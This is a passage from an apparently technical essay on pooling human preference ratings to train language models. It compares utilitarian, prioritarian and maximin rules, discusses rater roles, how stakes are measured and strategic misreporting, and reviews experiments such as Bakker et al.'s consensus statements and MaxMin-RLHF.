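The guarantee does not help much with individual raters, because it requires n to be much larger than d. Reward models often use thousands of features (d), while a typical LM Arena user cast fewer than three votes (n). In practice, the parties have to be groups, and the choice of groups matters. If a developer sorts raters by country, but half of each country's raters favour the first response and half the last, every party's vote splits evenly and the compromise disappears again.

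Zhong and colleagues also assume that the comparisons vary in every feature, that the parties differ enough to reveal all the shared patterns, and that nobody misreports their preferences to gain influence.

Group labels are more useful to a developer who applies priority to whole lives. When stakes are small, the prioritarian rule is a weighted sum, so the developer needs only the average stake at each level of lifetime well-being, not how much stakes vary within it. If labels sorted raters by how well their lives are going, the prioritarian would therefore face the utilitarian's problem once for each group.

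### Asking for more than one choice between two responses

In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) show how much a second question can add under strong assumptions. They assume that a person's well-being from a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, that the squares of each person's weights add up to 1, that raters never make mistakes, and that developers can find two responses that differ in any combination of features the developers choose.

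Under these conditions, a utilitarian needs only one comparison from each rater. Someone who cares mostly about brevity usually picks the briefer of two random responses. If the developer records how the chosen response differs from the rejected one and averages this over random questions, the result is proportional to that person's weights. The constant of proportionality is the same for everyone, so averaging over many people who each answer one question gives the population's average weights. The developer can then use these weights to calculate the average well-being any response would produce.

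One comparison per rater does not identify the variance, even with every possible question available. If half the people want long answers and half want short ones, equally strongly, every question splits the vote evenly. A population divided in the same way over formality would produce the same votes, even though only the first population would disagree about the value of a long answer with a neutral tone.

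Asking each rater two different questions reveals a division over answer length, because the people who choose the longer answer to one question also tend to choose it for the other. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater identify the whole distribution of preferences, not only its variance, although estimating the finer details takes more raters. They extend the result to raters who make Bradley–Terry errors.

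A single question is also enough if raters report whether their preference is strong. Few people strongly prefer either response in a population that hardly cares, whereas a divided population has many people who strongly prefer each one. Almost any definition of "strong" works, as long as all raters use the same one and the developer controls how far apart the two responses are. The annotators in *WorldJen* used such labels very differently, so raters may often not share a definition.

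The most restrictive assumption is that each person's squared weights add up to 1. This allows people to have unequal stakes in a particular question, but not unequal stakes overall. Someone to whom all the AI's answers matter ten times as much as they do to others gets the same total weight as everyone else.

One objective that Ge and colleagues propose is average well-being minus a multiple of its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. This rule is not prioritarian, and it can penalise improvements that hurt nobody. If everyone is at 10, the score is 10. If half the people then rise to 20, the average is 15 and the standard deviation is 5, so with a multiple of 2 the score falls to 5. A prioritarian would do better to estimate the whole distribution and apply g to it.

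Developers can also show raters three responses and ask for the best. In Zhong and colleagues' example, reliable raters would choose the first and last responses half the time each and never the middle one, while an indifferent population would choose each response a third of the time. The developer can therefore tell the populations apart from one answer per rater, without knowing who gave it. But choosing the response with the most first places would be a mistake, because a concave rule selects the middle response, which no reliable rater ranks first.

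Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove a general version for people whose utilities follow a joint normal distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. How utilities for different responses vary together can't be determined from pairwise votes. For example, if all responses have the same average utility, every pairwise vote splits evenly, however the utilities vary together. Best-of-three answers are enough to identify both the averages and how the utilities vary together.

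Before estimating anything, however, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues shift each person's utilities to average zero and fix the overall scale. This discards the utility levels that a prioritarian needs, so the developer would have to recover them from something like the refusal in the earlier example. A normal distribution is also symmetric, so it poorly describes a population in which a few people have far more to lose than anyone has to gain.

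Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis likewise find that one comparison per rater is not enough for egalitarian rules. Halpern and colleagues report that their model assumes that well-being is linear in features and that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, the result is a reason to collect three-way feedback.

Halpern and colleagues also mention response times, which could indicate how strongly a rater prefers the response they chose. Developers can record these without asking raters more questions. But response times also depend on reading speed and the length of the answers, so a developer would need to know how time relates to strength of preference and whether that relation is the same for every rater.

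### Which limits also apply to the utilitarian rule

Ge and colleagues' result for utilitarians depends on their assumptions about features and weights. Shirali and colleagues prove that without such assumptions, anonymous comparisons aren't enough to determine which response has the higher average reward, even with only two responses and two types of people. Halpern and colleagues add that average welfare can't be recovered unless the probability of choosing a response rises linearly with the stake.

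Variance is part of the reason. Applying the earlier expansion to the logistic curve gives

share of votes ≈ σ(d) + ½ · σ″(d) · (variance of stakes)

where d is again the average stake. If everyone gains 1 from a response, it wins 73 per cent of the vote. If half gain 2 and the others gain nothing, the average is still 1 but the response wins only 69 per cent. A developer who took everyone to be alike would estimate the average gain at 0.80. Utilitarians don't care about variance for its own sake, but they need to know it to read the votes correctly.

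Collecting more answers from each person solves the problem. The October 2026 study that reported the LM Arena figures shows how many are needed if repeated answers are independent Bradley–Terry choices. The number of times each person must repeat a comparison grows in proportion to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two of the AI models being compared, and no method can achieve slower growth.

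The proof uses the fact that k answers from each person determine only the population averages of p, p², and so on up to pᵏ, where p is a person's chance of choosing the first model. The person's stake is proportional to log(p/(1 − p)), which no finite combination of those powers reproduces exactly. Two populations can therefore match on every observable average while their average stakes have opposite signs. The same problem arises for common concave functions of well-being, so a prioritarian who knew the baseline would still need repeated answers.

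The number of repeats grows slowly as the gap shrinks, roughly doubling when the gap falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. For the same reduction, a simpler method that estimates each person's stake within its possible range and averages the results would multiply the number of repeats by about 10,000, because its errors don't cancel out between people. Another method draws a random number of repeats for each person, and in one set of simulations it needed between 1 and 2.24 on average. Even so, some people have to answer the same question many times, and they may remember their earlier answers.

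Shirali and colleagues consider the opposite extreme, in which someone of every type answers every comparison. If all of them follow the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of a unanimous vote for A rather than for B are e raised to the sum of the raters' stakes. A developer can therefore train a policy towards the highest average reward using only the unanimous votes. In a test with Llama-3-8B and three simulated types of user, the trained policy's ranking matched the true average in 71.7 per cent of cases with this method, up from 67.4 per cent without it.

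With more types, unanimous votes become rare. In the ten-person case, eight people gain 2 from A and two lose 10. If each person is a separate type, unanimous votes for B are about 55 times as common as unanimous votes for A, because the stakes sum to −4, but all ten people choose B only about four times in 100 million. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, a loss function that trains the policy directly must discard every record containing a disagreement if it is to find the utilitarian optimum reliably. Developers can avoid discarding these records by fitting a separate reward model to each type and averaging the scores, provided that they know each rater's type and have enough answers from each type.

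## Whose welfare the ratings express, and how much each person has at stake

Averaging those scores gives average well-being only if raters judge each response by how good it is for themselves. Developers usually ask instead which response is more helpful, truthful or harmless, and a rater may answer as an employee following instructions, as a judge of the facts, or as a member of the public.

### Three reasons to listen to a rater

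Coyne (2026) names these roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. In the extension model, raters apply the developers' views to cases the developers have no time to judge, so a developer who disagrees with a rater can overrule them. OpenAI's InstructGPT project worked this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they preferred raters who agreed with them at least 75 per cent of the time.

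In the evidence model, a rating is a reason to believe something about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or about a community's views, such as whether most people find a word offensive. In the authority model, raters settle the question because they represent the public, much as a legislature does. Coyne thinks this requires that the group of raters be random or representative, and that developers agree to be bound by the result.

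A social welfare function takes people's well-being as its input, but none of these is a report of the rater's own well-being. The roles therefore require different ways of pooling.

| What the rating is | Whose answer should count for more | Place for priority to the worse off |
|---|---|---|
| An extension of the developers' views | Raters who judge as the developers would | Only in the instructions |
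| Evidence about a fact | More reliable raters | None |
| Evidence about a community's views | Nobody, if the sample is representative | None |
| An exercise of authority | Depends on what is fair | Possible |
| A report of the rater's own well-being | People with more at stake | Yes, through the concave function |

The clearest case is when ratings are evidence about facts. Suppose that raters make independent mistakes and that two answers are equally likely before anyone judges them. The most accurate way to pool the judgements is to give a rater who is right with probability p a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), regardless of how well off they are. A rater who is right 90 per cent of the time gets 2.20 and one who is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41, so one good rater outweighs five mediocre ones. If a developer doubled some raters' weight on a dosage question because they were poor, the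 answer would become less accurate, which would harm poor patients along with everyone else.

Priority to the worse off can still matter after the losses have been estimated. Suppose the developer wants to know how much the two people at level 20 would lose from response A. If a social worker can estimate this better than those two people can, the social worker's estimate deserves more weight. But the concave function still applies to the two people's welfare levels, not the social worker's.

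Coyne recommends separate training data for separate qualities: the extension model for tone, the evidence model for factual accuracy and offensiveness, and the authority model for political controversies. That seems right, and it means a developer shouldn't apply one concave rule to all the ratings. But many existing datasets can't be separated this way. InstructGPT's raters had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne notes that such an instruction doesn't make clear whether raters should follow company policy, community standards or their own judgement.

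Even raters who express their own preferences may care about other people. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) shows that if voters give any weight to the common good, the worst-case welfare loss of some voting rules no longer grows with the number of options.

However, a concave rule can select the wrong response when raters are public-spirited. In the basic ten-person case, eight people at level 80 gain 2 each from response A and two at level 20 lose 6 each, so A raises average well-being by 0.4. If all ten raters report the effect on the average instead of on themselves, each appears to the developer to gain 0.4 from A. The square-root rule then selects A, although it favours B when applied to people's true well-being levels.

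### Ratings with no preference behind them

Some ratings may not reflect anyone's welfare, or any settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared pairs of ratings that one person had given to the same or very similar material on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20 per cent). In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, they differed by that much in 240 of 673 pairs (36 per cent).

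The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem. The 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and for four of those pairs the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, the ratings of the two prompts still differed by more than 30 points in 17 per cent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in different words.

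Ghafouri and colleagues then examined the 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in which the prompt and response were identical. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", where the rater had no real preference. For example, one person rated a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 14 cases, people seemed to construct their preferences on the spot, such as by giving scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified the cases by their own reading of the content. They also looked only at inconsistent ratings, so their counts can't establish how common non-attitudes are overall.

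In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, and filtering out the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Part of the gap may come from the scale's upper limit, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model. But demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so filtering would probably not remove mainly one kind of person.

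Treating these ratings as measures of welfare can understate or overstate what a person has at stake. Scores of 100 and 0 for the reactor request average 50, as if the rater were neutral about sabotage. A score of 100 for "Hi there! How can I help you today?" looks like a large benefit if the same person isn't asked again.

### People who are affected but never rate

Suppose the two people at level 20 never rate anything. The data then contain eight votes for A and none for B. Giving the two people extra weight doesn't help, because they have no votes to weight.

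Conitzer and colleagues distinguish the people an AI system affects from the smaller group whom developers can ask. A representative sample narrows the gap, but it can still miss small groups. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the population, a random sample of 50 raters has a 61 per cent chance of including none of its members. Coyne adds that people in a particular situation are often the only ones who can foresee how a decision will harm them. On the evidence model, this is a reason to recruit more of them than their share of the population would warrant, because otherwise the developer may never learn about the harm.

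Developers can also try to predict how the missing people would have answered. Jury learning, an early example that Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, models every rater in a dataset and lets the developer choose which people or groups decide a case, and in what proportions. In 2023, Eve Fleisig and colleagues applied a related idea to hate speech. The people an offensive text targets may be a small minority of raters, so the majority can outvote them on whether it is offensive. Fleisig's system predicted which group a text was about and how individual raters would score it, then combined the two predictions to estimate how members of that group would rate it.

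Conitzer and colleagues later proposed a more general version for language models. A developer would train a model to predict a person's rating from their characteristics, create a large set of profiles that represents everyone affected, and predict a rating for each profile. A social welfare function would then combine the predicted ratings.

Predicting absent people's ratings can give them some influence, but the predictions are based on people who did rate. Someone without internet access may differ from online raters of the same age and income in the ways that matter. Like the ratings, the predictions also lack welfare levels and units that can be compared between people.

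Another solution is to appoint someone to speak for the people who can't take part. *Democracy and Proportionality* (Brighouse and Fleurbaey, 2010) argues that everyone's interests should have effective representation in proportion to their stakes, and that people should represent themselves whenever they can. Young children, future generations and some people with severe cognitive disabilities need trustees, who would receive the share of power due to the people they represent. The trustee should be whoever is most likely to understand the person's interests, and the right choice can vary with the subject. Parents may be the best judges of a child's immediate needs but have no special insight into the child's long-term political interests.

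### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey's main principle is that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." The principle supports equal votes in a national election, where everyone has roughly the same amount at stake. But when a decision affects a few people greatly and the rest very little, equal votes put the few under the control of people who have little reason to care.

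The principle also explains some familiar limits on majority rule. People should decide for themselves what to believe and where to live, because these choices mainly concern them, and local people should decide local matters. In AI training, people whom a response can't affect should have no vote on it, which would exclude many paid raters unless they served as trustees or witnesses.

A person has a stake in a decision if it affects their interests, and strong feelings about it are not enough. Experts don't get extra votes either, because knowing more about a subject doesn't give anyone the right to represent other people's interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey make an exception, which is a version of the evidence model, for votes in which everyone has the same interests and people differ only in what they know.

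They also prove that weighted voting can reproduce a prioritarian ranking. For each pair of options A and B, give person i a vote with the weight

|g(wᵢ(A)) − g(wᵢ(B))|

where g is the concave function. If people vote for the option that is better for them, the option with more weighted votes is also the one with the higher sum of g. The weights for A add up the winners' gains in g and the weights for B add up the losers' losses, so comparing them is the same as comparing the two sums. Majority cycles can't occur, because the result always follows a single numerical ranking.

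When the weights are computed with the square root, each of the eight people in the basic case has a weight of 0.11 and each of the two has a weight of 0.73. B wins by 1.46 to 0.89, as it does when the developer adds the square roots directly. With plain stakes as the weights, A wins by 16 to 12, as it does under the utilitarian sum. The developer still needs the vote because a stake measures how much a person could gain or lose, but not which option they prefer.

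Someone can accept proportional power without accepting the prioritarian version. Under the square-root weights, a person at level 20 who would lose 6 has about twice the voting power of a person at level 80 who would lose the same amount. A critic could say that the two deserve an equal say because they are equally affected, and that concern for the worse off should guide the choice of policy, not the allocation of votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that if the measure of stakes ignores social justice, the procedure will sometimes work against social justice.

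### Counting a stake twice

Weighting by stake suits votes that record only which option each person prefers. If the data already include the size of each person's gain or loss, multiplying by the stake counts that size twice.

| What each person contributes | Total for A | Total for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 8 | 2 | A |
| One vote, weighted by stake | 8 × 2 = 16 | 2 × 6 = 12 | A |
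| Gain or loss, weighted by stake again | 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 | 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 | B |

In the last row, a loss of 6 receives a weight of 6 and so counts as 36. This double counting ignores how badly off the two people are, so it isn't prioritarian, even though the square-root rule also selects B here. If both people were at level 80, B would still win by 72 to 32, but the square-root rule would select A.

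Weighting noisy votes by stake can cause the same mistake without anyone multiplying two stakes together, because the votes already reflect stakes to some extent. Suppose all the stakes in the ten-person case are a tenth as large and everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model. Each of the eight gains 0.2 from A and picks it 55 per cent of the time, while each of the two loses 0.6 and picks B 65 per cent of the time. A's total gain of 1.6 exceeds its total loss of 1.2. But if the developer weights the votes by stake, the eight give A an expected lead of 0.16 and the two give B an expected lead of 0.35, so B wins. Unweighted votes would have given the correct utilitarian result.

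A developer therefore has to know what the ratings already contain before adding weights, and whether those weights already give priority to the worse off before adding more. If the weights come from differences in square roots, also taking the square root of the scores would give the worse off more priority than the developer intended.

### Ways to measure a stake

The simplest way to measure stakes is to ask people how much a response matters to them. This takes little effort, but people use rating scales differently and may exaggerate. Stakes can also be hard to express as one number. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) points out that they may have several dimensions that are hard to compare, and that a measure in money can miss dignity, rights or irreversible harm. It suggests that reporting classes of affected people separately is sometimes more honest than putting everything on one scale.

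Developers could estimate stakes by group instead. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, describe a city voting on taller buildings with affordable housing. Suppose 10 per cent of residents are renters at risk of losing their homes, and each gains 100 units of welfare if the plan passes. The other 90 per cent are homeowners, who each gain 1 unit if it fails. If every vote counts equally, the homeowners win, although passing the plan would produce about 11 times as much welfare as rejecting it.

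The estimate doesn't have to be precise in that example, because the plan passes whenever a renter's vote counts more than nine times as much as a homeowner's, and the true ratio is 100. Flanigan and colleagues prove that, in general, the worst-case guarantee weakens only in proportion to the error in the estimated stakes. The ten-person case leaves less room for error. If the two people lose 19 each, their stakes are 9.5 times as large as the others', and B wins as long as the developer estimates the ratio at more than 4. If they lose 10 each, the true ratio is only 5, and an estimate below 4 still gives the wrong answer.

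Group averages also hide differences between members. A low-income student who already knows about the Pell Grant gains nothing from reading about it again, but would receive the same weight as one who has never heard of it.

Exposure to the system is a poor guide to a person's stake by itself, although it is easy to measure from usage records. Someone who asks a chatbot 200 trivial questions, each worth 0.01 units, has a total stake of 2. Someone whose loan application the same model assesses once may have a stake of 10 and never use the chatbot. Counting uses would give nearly all the weight to the person with less to lose. Developers would have to multiply the number of encounters by the effect of each one, and include people who appear only in other users' prompts.

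Outside data on income, health or life satisfaction could help estimate welfare levels, which a prioritarian needs anyway. These data don't directly measure stakes, because a stake is the difference between two outcomes and a survey usually records only one. To estimate the stake in the Pell Grant case, a developer could show the information to a random subset of students and compare how many in each group later receive aid. This would provide good evidence but is practical only for a few important questions.

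The remaining approach makes people give something up for each vote, so that they use their votes where they care most. If they give up money, the result favours the rich. Suppose £1,000 is worth 5 units of well-being to someone at level 20 and 1 unit to someone at level 80. In the ten-person case, each of the eight would pay up to £2,000 for a gain of 2 units, and each of the two would pay up to £3,800 to avoid a loss of 19. The bids favour A by £16,000 to £7,600, although the two people would lose 38 units in total under A and the other eight would gain only 16.

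Flanigan and colleagues use votes instead of money, giving each voter a fixed number to divide among several decisions. Suppose each of the ten people has ten votes for two questions. On the choice between A and B, the eight who prefer A each have 2 units at stake, and the two who prefer B each have 19. On the other question, the eight each have 18 at stake and the two each have 1. If everyone divides their votes in proportion to their stakes, the eight cast one vote each for A and the two cast 9.5 each for B, so B wins by 19 to 8.

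This works because everyone has the same total at stake. If both questions were worth 2 to each of the eight and 19 to each of the two, all ten people would split their votes evenly and A would win by 40 to 10. Vote budgets reveal which questions matter most to a person, but not whether everything matters more to one person than to another. So Flanigan and colleagues' welfare guarantee gets weaker as people's total stakes become more unequal.

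### When a false report pays

Once raters know that levels and stakes affect the result, they have a reason to misreport them. In the basic ten-person case, suppose the eight people at level 80 claim to be at level 10. Each person's gain of 2 then adds 0.30 to the sum of square roots instead of 0.11. The total for A rises to 2.41, against 1.46 for B, so the square-root rule now selects A. Any claimed level below about 29 would have been enough.

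The utilitarian sum gives people no reason to lie about their welfare levels, because levels cancel out of the comparison. But it does reward people for exaggerating their stakes. If the two people claimed to lose 9 each instead of 6, B would win by 18 to 16.

The more priority a rule gives to the worse off, the more people can gain by understating their welfare level. Someone at level 80 who claims to be at 10 multiplies the weight on a small gain of theirs by 2.8 under the square-root rule, by 8 at γ = 1 and by 64 at γ = 2. Under maximin, a single liar can decide the result. If one of the eight claims to be at 5 under B and 7 under A, that person appears to be the worst off, and the rule selects A.

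People can also misreport simple preferences, so hiding levels from the rule doesn't end the problem. In the earlier example with three responses, ordinary RLHF puts B first because B wins 70 per cent of its comparisons and A wins 60 per cent. If three of the six people who rank the responses A, B, C pretend to prefer C to B, B's share falls to 55 per cent and A comes first. The lie raises total well-being in this example, but nothing guarantees that it will. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that collecting data then involves designing incentives as well as measuring opinions.

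Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, examine training methods that estimate a reward function for each rater. A method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. They show that neither Zhong and colleagues' method for maximising average welfare nor MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the welfare of the worst-off group, is strategyproof.

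Their example has two raters and two features. One rater cares only about the first feature and the other only about the second. Response a has ½ of each feature, while response b has ¾ of the first and none of the second. With honest reports, a has the higher total, 1 against ¾, and each rater gets ½. If the rater who cares about the first feature claims to dislike the second just as strongly, the apparent total for a drops to ½ while b stays at ¾, so the method selects b. The liar's well-being rises from ½ to ¾ and the honest rater's falls from ½ to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case a single strategic rater can destroy almost all the welfare that the best policy would have produced.

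### What truthful reporting costs

A rule can discourage exaggeration by ignoring the size of people's answers. Conitzer and colleagues describe three raters whose honest scores for a response are 3, 6 and 6, and who each want the pooled score to be close to their own. If the developer takes the average, the first rater can lower the result from 5 to 4 by reporting 0 instead of 3. The median would be 6 with either report.

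The median also doesn't reflect the size of extreme gains and losses when they are real. In the ten-person case, eight people gain 2 from A and two lose 19. The median effect is a gain of 2, so A wins, although the average effect is a loss of 2.2.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method (one that never rewards lying) achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case, where k is the number of raters. With ten raters, that is at most a tenth. Their proof uses a classic result that, with more than two options, a strategyproof voting rule must essentially either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one rater can give very low average welfare if the other nine want the opposite, and two fixed responses may both be useless to everyone.

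Because of the same result, *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims for a weaker guarantee. It assumes that each group cares only about how often the model gives its favourite response. Its method limits how much a group can gain by lying and makes it optimal for every group to name its true favourite, though groups may still misreport the rest of their ranking.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. It estimates how much each rater values each feature, along with a range of plausible errors. It takes the median across raters for every feature and selects the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible medians. With d features and n comparisons from each rater, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). The loss of average welfare approaches zero as the number of raters grows, provided each supplies enough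 comparisons.

These guarantees require that training can adjust each feature independently of the others, which is doubtful for language models because a more detailed answer is usually longer. The welfare guarantee also requires the median to approach the average as more raters join. This happens only if disagreement is balanced, a condition the sign estimator also needs. If a small group has far more at stake than everyone else, recruiting more people in the same proportions won't bring the median closer to the average.

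*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* studies rules that settle each deployment query by a separate vote. These rules are strategyproof if people's utilities are linear in known features, because each rater's report affects a query only through the side it supports. One such rule, which in effect lets a randomly chosen rater decide, has no limit on its worst-case welfare loss. The loss arises when a mildly opposed majority outvotes a small group with very strong preferences. In the paper's tests on real data about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, the rule lost only a limited share of the best achievable welfare. Those datasets mostly lack the extreme pattern, so the results are weak evidence that the loss would be limited on questions where a few people could lose a great deal.

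Payments could reward honesty directly. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) seeks a scheme that gives honest raters more influence or money over time. Such a scheme is promising when developers can eventually check an answer, as with a factual question. It is much harder to apply to people's reports of their own well-being, which nobody else can verify. Kleine Buening and colleagues also consider payments impractical in many real applications.

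A developer who wants to give priority to the worse off could instead estimate welfare levels and stakes from sources that raters don't control, and ask raters only which response they prefer. Brighouse and Fleurbaey observe that once the weights are fixed, people choosing between two options do best by voting sincerely. In the basic ten-person case, the square-root weights give each of the two people about 6.6 times as much power as each of the eight. B wins as long as this ratio stays above 4, so the outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of about 1.6 without changing the result.

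## Whether the choice of rule changes what trained models do

Outside estimates of how well off people are and how much they have at stake are worth collecting only if a concave rule that uses them changes how the trained model behaves. In the earliest large trial, changing the rule made no detectable difference.

### Consensus statements chosen by three rules

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) recruited people in the UK, in groups of four or five, to write short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, used each group's opinions to generate statements that everyone in the group might endorse. Participants then rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. Altogether, 3,211 people took part in training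 and testing.

The researchers used the ratings to train a reward model that predicts how much a person would agree with a statement, given that person's opinion. For each new question, Chinchilla generated 16 candidate statements, and the reward model scored each one for every member of the group. An isoelastic function combined the members' scores for each candidate, and the group saw the candidate with the highest combined score.

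More than 70 per cent of the time, groups preferred the statements chosen by average score to those of a Chinchilla model that had only been given instructions and examples. In 41 per cent of cases where a question had divided a group, every member agreed at least mildly with at least one of the chosen statements.

In a further experiment, the researchers chose statements in three ways: by the average of the predicted scores, by their product (the Nash rule) and by the lowest of them (maximin). They then applied the same three measures to the ratings people actually gave. Each rule's statements were meant to come out best on its own measure, but none did. Of the nine comparisons (three pairs of rules on three measures), only one differed reliably from chance. In that comparison, statements chosen by the average had a higher lowest rating than those chosen by maximin, the opposite of what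 was intended. If the nine comparisons were independent and the rules made no difference, at least one comparison would still appear to differ reliably about 37 per cent of the time.

### Why the three rules did equally well

Bakker and colleagues suggest that ranking by the average already helps the strongest dissenter, so all three rules tend to favour the same statements. Their main results fit this explanation, since ranking by the average raised both the average rating and the lowest rating in the group above those of every baseline model.

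The candidate statements also differed little. All 16 came from the same model, given the same opinions, and statements chosen by their average ranking beat statements taken at random from that model in only about 60 per cent of comparisons. If the best candidate is only slightly better than an arbitrary one, two sensible ways of picking the best can't produce very different results. On roughly half the questions, everyone in the group had also started on the same side.

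The Nash rule in particular is close to the average on a scale like this one, and unevenness changes which statement wins only when the averages are almost tied. Suppose one statement gets a 5 from all five members of a group and another gets 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6. The averages are equal, but the geometric means are 5 and 4.92, so the Nash rule picks the first statement. If one of the sixes became a seven, the second statement would win under both rules, with a geometric mean of 5.07.

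Maximin should have differed more, but it depends on the lowest prediction, which is less reliable than the average. Suppose five people like a statement equally and the reward model makes independent, normally distributed errors of the same typical size for each of them. The error in the lowest of the five predictions then has a standard deviation about 1.5 times that of the error in their average. If statements differ mainly in qualities that everyone appreciates, such as clarity, the average identifies the better ones more accurately, and a statement chosen by the average can end up with a higher minimum than one chosen by maximin. This could explain the one surprising result. The predictions may also have lacked a common baseline across people, because the reward model learned only which of two statements the same person preferred.

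Leaving out a person's opinion had a clearer effect than changing the rule. The researchers sometimes withheld one or two members' opinions from Chinchilla without telling the group. Those members agreed with the resulting statements about half a point less than the others, but rated the writing quality about the same.

### Maximin for groups with different tastes

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, tested maximin on raters whose preferences differed by design. They began with what they call an impossibility result for training with a single reward model. Fitting one model to pooled comparisons recovers the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. Suppose 80 per cent of the comparisons come from people who don't care about length and 20 per cent from people who choose the shorter response nine times out of ten. The shorter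 response then wins 58 per cent of the pooled comparisons. This gives it a lead of 0.32 on the Bradley–Terry scale, compared with 2.20 if only the second group's answers were used.

The theorem sets a minimum for how far the resulting policy falls short of the best policy for a given group. That minimum is proportional to ε(1 − s), where s is the group's share of the data and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. Small groups with unusual preferences therefore fare worst. "Impossibility" is a strong word for this result, because the theorem compares the pooled policy with one built for a single group. When groups conflict, no shared policy, including a maximin policy, can match that standard for all of them. The result is a good reason to stop pooling the comparisons, but it doesn't favour maximin over adding up the groups' separate rewards.

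Chakraborty and colleagues find the groups with a form of expectation-maximisation. The developer starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices. The developer then refits each model to the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The developer must know which answers came from the same person and decide in advance how many groups to look for.

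Training then proceeds in rounds. In each round, the developer estimates the current policy's average reward for every group and adjusts the policy to raise the reward of the group with the lowest average. The usual penalty keeps the policy close to the original model.

In a small test, GPT-2 learned to write film reviews from simulated preferences. An 80 per cent majority wanted positive reviews and a 20 per cent minority wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced long, positive reviews, whereas maximin training produced short, positive ones. The groups were easy to reconcile because each was indifferent to what the other wanted.

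The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the raters. When the two groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 67 per cent of one group's choices and 70 per cent of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72 per cent for that group and 42 per cent for the minority, below the 50 per cent expected from chance. The researchers then trained policies for three pairs of groups and measured how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, favoured the trained model's answers over the original model's.

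| Group | Single reward model, groups 10 to 1 | Single reward model, equal groups | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, larger group | 55.1% | 56.0% | 57.5% |
| Pair 1, smaller group | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| Pair 2, larger group | 54.0% | 53.7% | 54.5% |
| Pair 2, smaller group | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| Pair 3, larger group | 56.0% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| Pair 3, smaller group | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

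Compared with pooled training on the lopsided data, maximin raised the smaller group's win rate by 10 to 15 points without lowering the larger group's. However, the researchers appear to have trained the maximin model on equal numbers of raters from each group, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. Against that column, the smaller group gained 8, 2 and 3 points. Each win rate comes from 50 prompts, so its standard error is about 7 points. The smaller group gained in all three pairs, which is encouraging, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

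The trial also can't separate the effect of maximin from the effect of clustering. The maximin model learned from two reward models, while the models it was compared with each learned from one. The trial didn't include a policy trained on the sum of the same two rewards, which would have shown how much the choice of rule contributed. Both groups did better under maximin than under pooled training, so a utilitarian would also have chosen the maximin model.

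Another weakness of this method is that raters can gain from lying, as Kleine Buening and colleagues showed in 2025. By 2026, researchers were comparing several rules on the same estimated preferences, which provided the comparison that had been missing.

### Pooled training is like following a random rater

In August 2026, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* introduced a way to work out what each rule does to every individual. It describes responses by a list of features and assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of them. A model's impact vector records how much more of each feature its choices deliver than a coin flip would:

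impact = average over questions of (features of A − features of B) × (probability that the model picks A − ½)

A person's welfare is the sum of the impact vector's entries, each multiplied by that person's weight on the feature. Suppose a model's impact is +0.3 on brevity and −0.1 on warmth. Someone with weights of 2 and 1 gains 0.5 compared with a coin flip, and someone with weights of −1 and 2 loses 0.5. Everyone's welfare is linear in the impact vector, so standard linear optimisation methods can find the best policy under many rules.

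The vector also shows what ordinary RLHF does in this setting. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero, as in the proof about the Borda count, gives

average of (features of A − features of B) × (share of raters who pick A − model's probability of picking A) = 0

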